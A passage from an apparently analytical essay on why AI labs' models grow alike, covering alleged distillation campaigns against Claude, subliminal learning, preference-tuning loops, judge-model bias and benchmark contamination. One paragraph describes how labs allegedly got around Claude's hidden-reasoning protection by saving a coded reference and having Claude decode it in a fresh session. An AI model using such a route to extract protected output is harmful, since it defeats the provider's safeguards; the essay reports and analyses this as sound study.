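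The advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests, because distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A lab still has to build a capable student model before that model can learn much from the teacher.

### Disclosed and alleged cases

Some developers disclose whose output they used. The K2 Team disclosed using OpenAI's and Alibaba's models, and Reuters found other examples in its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. American firms commonly use similar methods for models below the frontier, according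 to Mint.

The accusations are about undisclosed copying by the student's lab. Just Security reports that in 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also said that Chinese developers now combine synthetic data with large-scale cleaning and preference tuning.

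Anthropic has published counts. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post from February, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks. Its September report gives these figures:

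| Lab accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges claimed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts don't measure how much the labs' models learned from Claude. Many of the exchanges were not new training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies as if they were Kimi's, and saved at least some of the replies for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. The large rise in DeepSeek's figure since February could reflect better detection as well as more copying.

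No independent check of the counts appears to be public. Only Anthropic has the logs, and it competes with the labs it accuses. In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six firms of distillation, including StepFun, which isn't in the table. They wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese firms' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Their advisory lists the models that each firm targeted, but it is unclear how much of it rests on evidence other than the American labs' own reports.

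The accused labs have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless and said that developers everywhere distil models, including American ones. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese firm SenseTime, described the accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

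Public evidence was also lacking in the argument over Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that when the US government accused Moonshot in July of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently. Researchers told Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that the claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Both sides could be partly right, since a lab can design a new kind of network and still train it on a rival's answers. The Straits Times reports that US officials and people familiar with Chinese developers disagree about whether distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up or only one of several.

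Claims that American labs copied Chinese models need the same scrutiny. Claude has sometimes misstated its identity, and commenters on the blog of Kilo, a maker of coding tools, disagree about whether contaminated web data can explain this. As with DeepSeek-V3, such mistakes are weak evidence of copying, and there is no better public evidence that Claude learned from a Chinese model.

### Can outsiders measure distillation?

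Researchers would not need the labs' logs if a finished model showed clear signs of distillation. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs by testing whether a model contradicts itself about its identity and by comparing its responses with other models' at several levels of detail. Most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation by these measures. The exceptions were Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

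Base models also scored higher than models that had gone through later training, so distillation during SFT can't be the only source of these signs. Some may come from crawled web pages, as can a rival's name in a model's output. Later training may also hide the signs, so a low score doesn't rule out distillation.

Another weakness of similar responses as evidence is that they don't show which lab copied the other, or whether either did, since both models may have learned from the same human text.

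If a lab distils Claude, its next model should pick up more of the habits that first appeared in the latest Claude than of the new habits in GPT or Gemini. Researchers could test this using archived models and their release dates, without access to training data. A lab that thinks its model is being distilled could run a stronger test by giving suspected accounts answers with rare but harmless wording, then looking for that wording in the other lab's next model. It would need to compare the result with models from labs that never received those answers.

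### Subliminal learning

A student might also pick up traits that don't appear in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiments, a teacher told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than before.

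The effect depends on how the two models started. Suppose that they begin with identical weights and that fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. If the student takes one small training step to match the teacher's output on any text, its own weights change by approximately

student's change = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where η is the size of the step and *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The product of the student's change and Δ is η|*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. If the models start from different weights, *J* is no longer the same for both, and the guarantee disappears. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, and in their experiments traits generally did not pass between models with unrelated starting points.

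Later work suggests that the effect is fragile even when the starting points match. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The LoRA's rank determines how many weights it adds.

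When the teacher favored wolves, the student named them 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning, 50.4% after fine-tuning at rank 32, and only 10.3% at rank 512. The rank with the strongest effect differed between animals, and the effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation. Removing the system prompt used in training reduced the rank-32 student's rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

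These results can't explain everything Cloud and colleagues found. Their clearest examples came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to be a major cause of similarity between labs that train their own base models. It is a more plausible cause among companies that fine-tune the same open model. If a lab starts a new model from its predecessor's weights and trains it on the predecessor's output, subliminal learning could also help the lab's own quirks persist, which would preserve differences between labs.

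### Which way the influence runs

Ordinary distillation has a direction, and the common pool in the two-lab example does not. Suppose that Lab A, at 30, is now the teacher and Lab B, at 70, the student. Lab B takes 20% of its first training mix from Lab A's model, and Lab A takes nothing from Lab B. The gap over later generations depends on what Lab B keeps:

| What Lab B trains on | Gap after generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
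|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and fresh answers from Lab A | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Original data and every set of answers so far | 32 | 27 | 23 | 11 |
| Previous model's behaviour and fresh answers | 32 | 26 | 20 | 4 |

Lab A stays at 30 throughout, so the consensus moves towards it. The average falls from 50 to 46 in the first generation, and to about 32 after ten generations if Lab B builds on its previous models. The same convergence towards a common pool would have left the average at 50. A popular teacher can therefore influence the consensus much more than one would expect from a single model.

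Students of the same teacher also become more alike. A third lab that starts at 90 and copies Lab A at the same rate moves to 78 in the first generation, while Lab B moves to 62. The gap between the two students narrows from 20 points to 16, although neither trains on the other's output. Influence can also pass along a chain. If Lab B gets 20% of its training influence from Claude, and another lab gets 20% from Lab B's model, then 4% of the other lab's training influence comes from Claude, even if that lab has never used Claude.

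The US agencies say DeepSeek drew on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, but serving as its teachers would not have made those four models more similar to one another. Distillation could explain the strong agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 in Nakayashiki and Watanabe's test only if one of those models had learned from the other, or both had learned from a third, and there is no good public evidence of this.

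A teacher that keeps changing also stays ahead of its students. Suppose that Lab A's model moves *d* points further away in each generation, while Lab B builds on its previous model and takes a share *a* from the latest teacher. The gap then settles at

final gap = *d*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

With *d* = 2 and *a* = 0.2, Lab B's model ends up 8 points behind. So even distillation that compounds doesn't make two models identical while the teacher is still changing.

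We don't know which row of the table best describes real labs. At least one lab seems to want fresh answers, since MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to Tom's Hardware, but that is compatible with all three rows. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but hasn't established whether each model inherited weights or old transcripts from the one before. Some compounding seems likely, because saved answers cost almost nothing to reuse and developers have generally started updates from the previous model's weights. It could continue at least until a lab replaces both its base model and its old data.

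### When copying encourages more copying

The incentive to distil can grow as more labs do it. Each lab that distils and cuts its prices makes it harder for the remaining labs to fund independent development, which gives them another reason to distil.

Access can also become cheaper with use. The resellers that Uren describes keep prices low partly by selling logs of their customers' conversations to model makers. Low prices attract more customers, who produce more logs. Most of these customers are students, programmers and other ordinary users, so the supply of training data would keep growing even if no lab queried Claude directly. A student model's popularity can also bring in training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to gather developers' sessions, which it then replayed through Claude.

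However, copying helps less as the student catches up. A student that already matches its teacher on a task can learn little from more of the teacher's answers, and a lab that hopes to overtake the teacher needs other methods. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. Distillation therefore reinforces itself as it spreads through the market but weakens as models become alike. MiniMax's switch suggests that new releases from the teacher restart the process.

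Copying could also reduce the number of independent teachers. If price cuts stop a leading lab from recovering its costs, it may spend less on new models or start distilling a rival's models. The consensus would then depend more on the remaining teachers.

### What teachers can do

Most countermeasures reduce copying and leave the copier somewhat worse off, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from the companies that use them.

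OpenAI's terms of use restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission. The alleged distillation campaigns suggest that these terms have little effect abroad on their own. They may have some effect alongside the threat of sanctions, since The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers recently asked their regulator to clarify the line between ordinary use and organised collection.

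Anthropic limits access to its models by blocking users in China, checking identities and banning suspicious accounts. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. Uren describes intermediaries who make fake identity documents, or travel to poorer countries and recruit real people to pass the checks. Stricter limits work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. But a lab that depends on customers can't withhold every model, and access limits don't apply to open-weight teachers such as GPT-OSS-120B.

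Claude hides its full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and having Claude turn the reference back into text. Another lab tried different techniques in more than 12,000 requests. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since added further protections, including summarizing the reasoning and blocking changes to earlier parts of a conversation. It hasn't published figures on how much these reduce copying.

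Labs try to detect distillers by looking for accounts with unusual traffic and using classifiers to recognise requests that seem designed for training. False alarms are a serious problem when distillers are rare. If 1% of accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of ordinary accounts, about half of the accounts it flags will be innocent. These errors matter because the US agencies suggest that providers secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

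Better protection for one model can also shift copying to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable, but gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American lab. If students all turn to the least protected teacher, they could become more alike even as total copying falls.

Partly effective countermeasures would help most where distillation doesn't compound. If they cut the share that Lab B takes from its teacher from 20% to 10%, and Lab B returns to its original data each generation, the gap would settle at 90% of its original size instead of 80%. If Lab B builds on its previous model, 35% of the gap would remain after ten generations instead of 11%, and it would still be shrinking.

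## Does preference tuning feed on the output of earlier models?

Preference tuning uses earlier models' output when a lab collects ratings of answers that earlier models wrote, or has an earlier model rate the answers. Developers of some open models do this, but most labs publish too little to show how common it is. In theory, labs that repeatedly train on selected answers can end up with nearly identical models without exchanging any text, as long as their raters prefer the same kinds of answers. The similarity levels off if each lab keeps reusing its own original data. In the open models that researchers have examined stage by stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually has a larger effect than preference tuning, and other labs' models wrote many of the SFT answers.

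### How ratings change a model

In standard preference tuning, the model that learns to predict raters' rankings is the reward model, and the language model learns to write answers that it scores highly. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the ideal result as

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β),

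where β is the strength of the penalty for moving far from the starting point and ∝ means "in proportion to". Highly scored answers gain probability at the expense of the rest, and they gain more when the penalty is weak. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

In the two-lab example, suppose both labs' raters like answers that end with a question, and tuning multiplies the odds of such an answer by four. The share of answers that end with a question rises from 30% to 63% for Lab A's model and from 70% to 90% for Lab B's. The gap falls from 40 points to 27, although neither lab has used the other's output. If human taste is stable and each lab starts every generation from its original data, the gap after tuning will be 27 points in every generation, so stable human taste is a shared cause.

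Ratings become part of a loop when they depend on earlier models. People who read a lot of AI text may come to prefer its style and then reward it in the next model. This loop is slow because it depends on people's tastes changing. A judge model creates a more direct loop, since its preferences can reach a new model within one generation. Even raters whose tastes stay the same can create a loop if they choose among an earlier model's answers and the lab trains the next model on the answers they chose.

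### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

Few developers release a copy of their model from each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, so much of the evidence comes from those models.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

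| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons in writing before it answers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips SFT and DPO) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three stages and ended with about the same variety, but their losses came at different stages. Think's SFT data was about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and trained on answers from more sources, including three GPT models. It regained a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost, but DPO then removed much of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine where the loss occurs. But they didn't test Instruct's SFT data on a fresh base model, so Instruct's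 38% loss combines Think's loss with a partial recovery.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following exact instructions. Stopping Think from reasoning in writing didn't restore its variety, which suggests that training had changed the answers it tends to give.

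These figures describe variety within one model, not agreement between labs. Parikh measured agreement by giving the one-word census to models from each stage and scoring their answers against those of the 105 released models. A lower score means more conventional answers:

| Average surprisal, in bits | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
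| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

SFT was the largest step in all three cases, partly because it taught the base models to answer questions. To separate this effect from a change in preferences, Parikh checked how each base model ranked the released models' most popular answers. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that share. This fits Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT amplifies preferences a base model already has.

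At least one shared answer first appeared during SFT. When Parikh asked models to pick any word, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity", the word the released models chose most often. After SFT it chose "serendipity" 14% of the time, but this fell to 2% after DPO and reinforcement learning. The SFT data included conversations with a simulated random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation and proposes training a model without those examples to test whether they caused the preference.

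Qiu and colleagues seem to place the main step later, at DPO. They compared long answers from Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B to 263 open-ended prompts. The distance between the two models in overall meaning was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, so DPO removed about a third of it. The answers also grew more alike when matched sentence by sentence, but their use of headings and of stock openings and closings diverged further.

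These results are compatible, because Qiu and colleagues' figures start after SFT. Base models need worked examples in the prompt before they answer reliably, so the researchers used them only as a reference. We therefore can't use the three distances to judge how much SFT contributed. The tasks also differ, since a one-word answer, unlike a long one, has no tone or structure for raters to reward. During DPO and reinforcement learning, Tülu's one-word answers moved slightly away from those of the released models, even as its long answers moved closer to Olmo's.

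The fall from 0.252 to 0.164 is weak evidence about rival labs because it comes from a single pair of models. One institute tuned both, perhaps with similar data and methods. Part of the fall may also reflect each model repeating itself more.

Later training doesn't always make a model more conventional. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, so Parikh attributes V3.2's much higher surprisal in the census to training after the base model.

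### Do judge models favour their relatives?

Models with less varied output can still win comparisons. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative writing task, the variety of Think's and Instruct's stories fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories per prompt to about 2.6, yet the judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A closely related model, GPT-4.1, had written some of Instruct's training answers.

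In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a relationship inflates scores. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged contests between the resulting students on two benchmarks.

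The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, averaged over the two students:

| Teachers that also served as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

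If two students are equally good on average, a score of 28% means that each wins 64% of contests when its own teacher judges and 36% when the other teacher does. The effect grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the student's training data and was stronger on subjective questions. The effect can't explain most of the 97% win rate for stories, because Think won just as often even though its SFT answers came from Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models.

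The score near zero in the last row means only that GPT-4o and Llama agreed about which student was better, and they would also agree if they shared a bias. For similarity between labs, agreement from a shared bias is a greater concern than a large score. A judge's favouritism towards related models would help preserve each lab's style if every lab used its own model as the judge, but it would pull all their models towards OpenAI's if every lab used GPT-4o.

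Li and colleagues also cite several studies in which judges favoured text they had written themselves. This preference has the same mixed effect on similarity. A preference for typical answers, however, would make labs' models more similar whichever judge the labs used. According to Parikh, Jiang and colleagues showed that judge models and reward models prefer typical answers.

### How much do labs share?

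Judges and raters can make labs' models more similar only to the extent that labs share them. Olmo 3's developers disclose that some of Instruct's preference pairs came from a GPT judge. Li and colleagues found that researchers commonly relied on the most advanced models, such as GPT-4, both to write training data and to evaluate the results. The prompts in their experiment came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that also contains answers from many models. A lab that tunes a model on such a dataset is training it on other developers' output as well as the ratings.

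These examples show that sharing happens, but we don't know how often the leading labs use the same reward models, preference datasets or data vendors, since most don't disclose their training data. Vendors could make labs' models more similar even if no earlier model is involved, because a company that recruits raters for several labs may give them similar instructions. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, also note that outsourced or geographically concentrated raters can introduce cultural biases. This would be a shared cause as long as people write the ratings themselves. If raters asked a chatbot for help, their ratings would also reflect the chatbot's preferences, and a lab that paid for human judgement would be training partly on a model's judgement without knowing it.

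### What happens when labs train on selected answers again and again?

People outside labs also select among model outputs. Ferbach and colleagues describe how users of the image generator Midjourney receive four pictures per request and choose one to enlarge. A public dataset contains the enlarged pictures, so developers who use it train on images that Midjourney generated and its users selected.

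In their theory, a model produces several candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The average rating rises in every round, by an amount that depends on how much the ratings still vary. Eventually only the highest-rated outputs remain. When there are many candidates, *t* rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of preference tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model that is 1/*t* as strong, so the effective penalty weakens with each generation.

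A small example shows what this does to the gap between labs. Each lab's model writes pairs of answers, and people choose one from each pair. When only one answer ends with a question, they choose it with probability *s*. Each lab then trains its next model only on the chosen answers from its own model. If a share *p* of the answers now end with a question, the next model's share rises by

gain = (2*s* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*).

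With *s* = 0.6, a mild preference, the two labs develop as follows:

| Answers that end with a question | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 30% | 34% | 53% | 76% | 97% |
| Lab B | 70% | 74% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| Gap, in points | 40 | 40 | 34 | 19 | 3 |

The gap between the labs' models almost disappears, even though the labs never see each other's output. The consensus moves from 50% to 98%, much further than one might expect from the raters' mild preference. The first round doesn't change the gap at all, so the process could go undetected in a study of one or two generations. Once both models are close to 100%, each round removes about a fifth of the remaining gap, as a compounding loop does.

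The result depends on both labs' raters having the same taste. If Lab A's raters chose answers without a closing question 60% of the time, its model would move towards ending 0% of its answers with a question, while Lab B's would move towards 100%.

The outcome also depends on what else the labs train on. Suppose 20% of each lab's training data is always its own original data and 80% is selected answers. Lab A then settles at 50% and Lab B at 82%, so the gap stops at 32 points. If both labs used the same original data, they would settle at the same level. Small-scale image experiments show the same tendency. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a generator produced more and more airplanes, the type of picture the simulated users liked best. Adding real pictures pulled the mix back towards the original, but a limited amount did not protect the generator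 when some of the selection was malicious.

### When taste changes or people disagree

Ferbach and colleagues assume that taste stays fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let it shift towards what the model produces, which makes the loop self-reinforcing. In the example, *s* would rise as closing questions became more common. At *p* = 0.5, a rise in *s* from 0.6 to 0.7 doubles the gain per round from 5 points to 10.

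Wei and colleagues show that if the model trains only on selected output, an answer with a large enough early lead displaces all others, so the final answer depends on the starting point. If every round includes enough reference data, training instead reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point.

Their theory covers one model, but it can be extended to two. If each lab's users learn to prefer what their own lab's model usually does, Lab A's users will come to dislike closing questions while Lab B's will come to like them, and the models will become less similar. If the same people use both models, they will judge both by the same preferences, and the models are more likely to converge. The speed at which preferences change also matters, because a lab that replaces its models every few months may do so before its raters' preferences have changed.

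People also disagree with one another. Falahati and colleagues study a model whose output is selected sometimes according to one taste and sometimes according to another. Under their conditions, which include many candidates and clearly different favourites, the model continues to produce both kinds of answer. Suppose the minority taste is used for 30% of the selections, and under each taste the other's favourites get at most 10% of the weight of its own. If the shares settle, the minority's favourites make up 22% to 33% of the total.

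Mixed tastes among raters preserve variety within a model, but they don't keep labs' models different from each other. Two labs with the same mix of raters would approach similar proportions of each kind of answer, whatever proportions they started with. If both ended at 70% of one kind and 30% of another, their models would give the same kind of answer 58% of the time, compared with 100% if both models gave only the same one kind.

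When labs also train on each other's selected output, the raters' influence becomes harder to predict. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two such models reach a single stable state if real data make up a large enough share of both models' training. But more selection by one model's users can make that model suit them less in the long run, because it also changes the other model, whose output the first model trains on.

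### What interrupts the process?

Fresh human ratings interrupt the loop that runs through judge models, because the next model no longer inherits a judge's preferences. But they don't stop repeated selection. In the example, the labs would still converge even if the 60% preference came from new people in every round. To stop that, a lab has to change the answers being rated as well as the raters, for instance by returning to its original base model or adding human-written examples that rivals don't have. Fresh ratings also do little to interrupt the slow loop if the new raters have read as much AI text as the old ones.

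Verifiable rewards replace preferences with a check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Every correct answer gets the same score, so by the formula for preference tuning, the check shouldn't favour one correct answer over another. RL-Zero, which used these rewards without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of its base model's variety. Verifiable rewards can still reduce a model's variety when one method succeeds more reliably than the others. On a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety.

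Such checks also don't work for tasks that have no correct answer. RL-Zero kept almost all of its variety in creative writing, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. A lab that wants better stories still needs raters or judges to decide which ones are better, and the effect on similarity depends on whether rival labs use the same ones.

A direct test would tune two different base models for several generations under three conditions: with the same judge model for both, with a different judge model for each, and with a separate group of human judges for each. If the models kept becoming more similar only with the shared judge model, that judge would be the cause. If they converged just as fast with separate groups of people, shared human taste would be enough to explain it.

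## Do shared benchmarks keep pulling labs together?

Shared benchmarks probably make labs' models more alike in the skills they test, and have less effect on everything else. This effect comes mostly from tests that people write rather than from earlier models' output, so it is a shared cause rather than a feedback loop. It weakens as the best models approach the top score, but labs then move to a harder test, often of much the same skill, so similarity can build up from one test to the next. Researchers have measured the effect on scores far better than the effect on behaviour.

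### How a score shapes a model

Goodhart pressure is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure once it becomes a target. Benchmark scores become targets because customers look at them. Ganhotra (2026) says in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that labs promote new models with their coding scores and that companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy.

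Benchmark scores influence a model long before its release. To choose pretraining data, a lab can train models on different mixtures and keep the mixture whose model scores best. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 did this extensively. A lab could judge a vendor's data the same way before buying it, though labs publish little about such purchases. Scores also affect which skills a lab trains, since a weak result on a test that rivals report is an obvious thing to fix. Near the end of development, a lab typically has several candidate versions that are good at different tasks. A clear lead on a popular leaderboard can decide which one it releases, according to Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

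Two labs that use the same benchmark scores to choose training data and candidate models will tend to make similar choices, even if neither sees the other's work. How alike their models become depends on what raised the scores. A score may rise because the model memorised the test, trained on close variants of its questions or practised that type of question, or because the lab picked the best of several candidates.

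### Leaked questions and near-duplicates

Memorising test questions has the narrowest effect. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that contained up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. The share of problems the models solved changed little with up to ten copies but rose sharply at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared.

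One hundred copies is about 2% of the largest model's training data, and a test is unlikely to leak into a web crawl at that rate by accident. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and leading models do remember parts of some tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each reproduced the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks.

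The models may have learned these details without training on the benchmark, because the projects are public. The fix had removed the lines that Claude quoted from Astropy, an astronomy library, so those lines also appear in older copies. In that case the models have memorized the same human-written code, which would make them alike on those tasks but hardly anywhere else.

Near-duplicates can have a wider effect. They have the same solution as a test question but different wording, so a filter that looks for matching text misses them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its later training data. They found near-duplicates of 76% of the problems in CodeForces and every problem in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these near-duplicates.

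The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, so the model had learned something that applied across the benchmark's questions. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, but the comparison for MuSR was weak because Olmo 3 was barely better than guessing on the related test.

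Accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points for Olmo 3 and two Qwen models even when near-duplicates made up only about 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real data. That rate must come from other benchmarks, because the search found no near-duplicates of MuSR. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the main fine-tuning experiments, and a better teacher model produced larger gains on MuSR, so the models may have learned some of Claude's reasoning as well as the test's format.

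### Practising a type of question

Labs can also prepare a model for a type of test without using anything that resembles its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, and they don't regard it as cheating. They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

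The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The difference between old and new models fell to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant, so the earlier difference came mostly from the older models' lack of practice.

Another experiment makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it. When the researchers listed the same answers as multiple-choice options, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU, because they had become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

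This kind of convergence is limited, because a model that already handles the format gains little from more practice. In the study, fine-tuning helped the newer models much less than the older ones. But the preparation may affect more than test scores. For example, Qwen's developers added instruction data to pretraining, which could also teach a model a particular way of answering ordinary requests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether different labs' models began to write alike.

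### When users vote

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million of these contests and found that some labs tested many private versions before a release. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over three months.

The best score among several versions is likely to be partly luck. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 50 about 2.2. The size of the advantage in points therefore depends on how widely the scores vary:

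| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain, in points | Standard deviation this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues' summary of their simulation | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues' fuller description of it | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena's reply | 50 | 11 | 5 |

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the variation in their simulation arbitrarily. It adds that its own figure assumes 3,000 votes and that the advantage shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of one model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, but the margins of error overlap.

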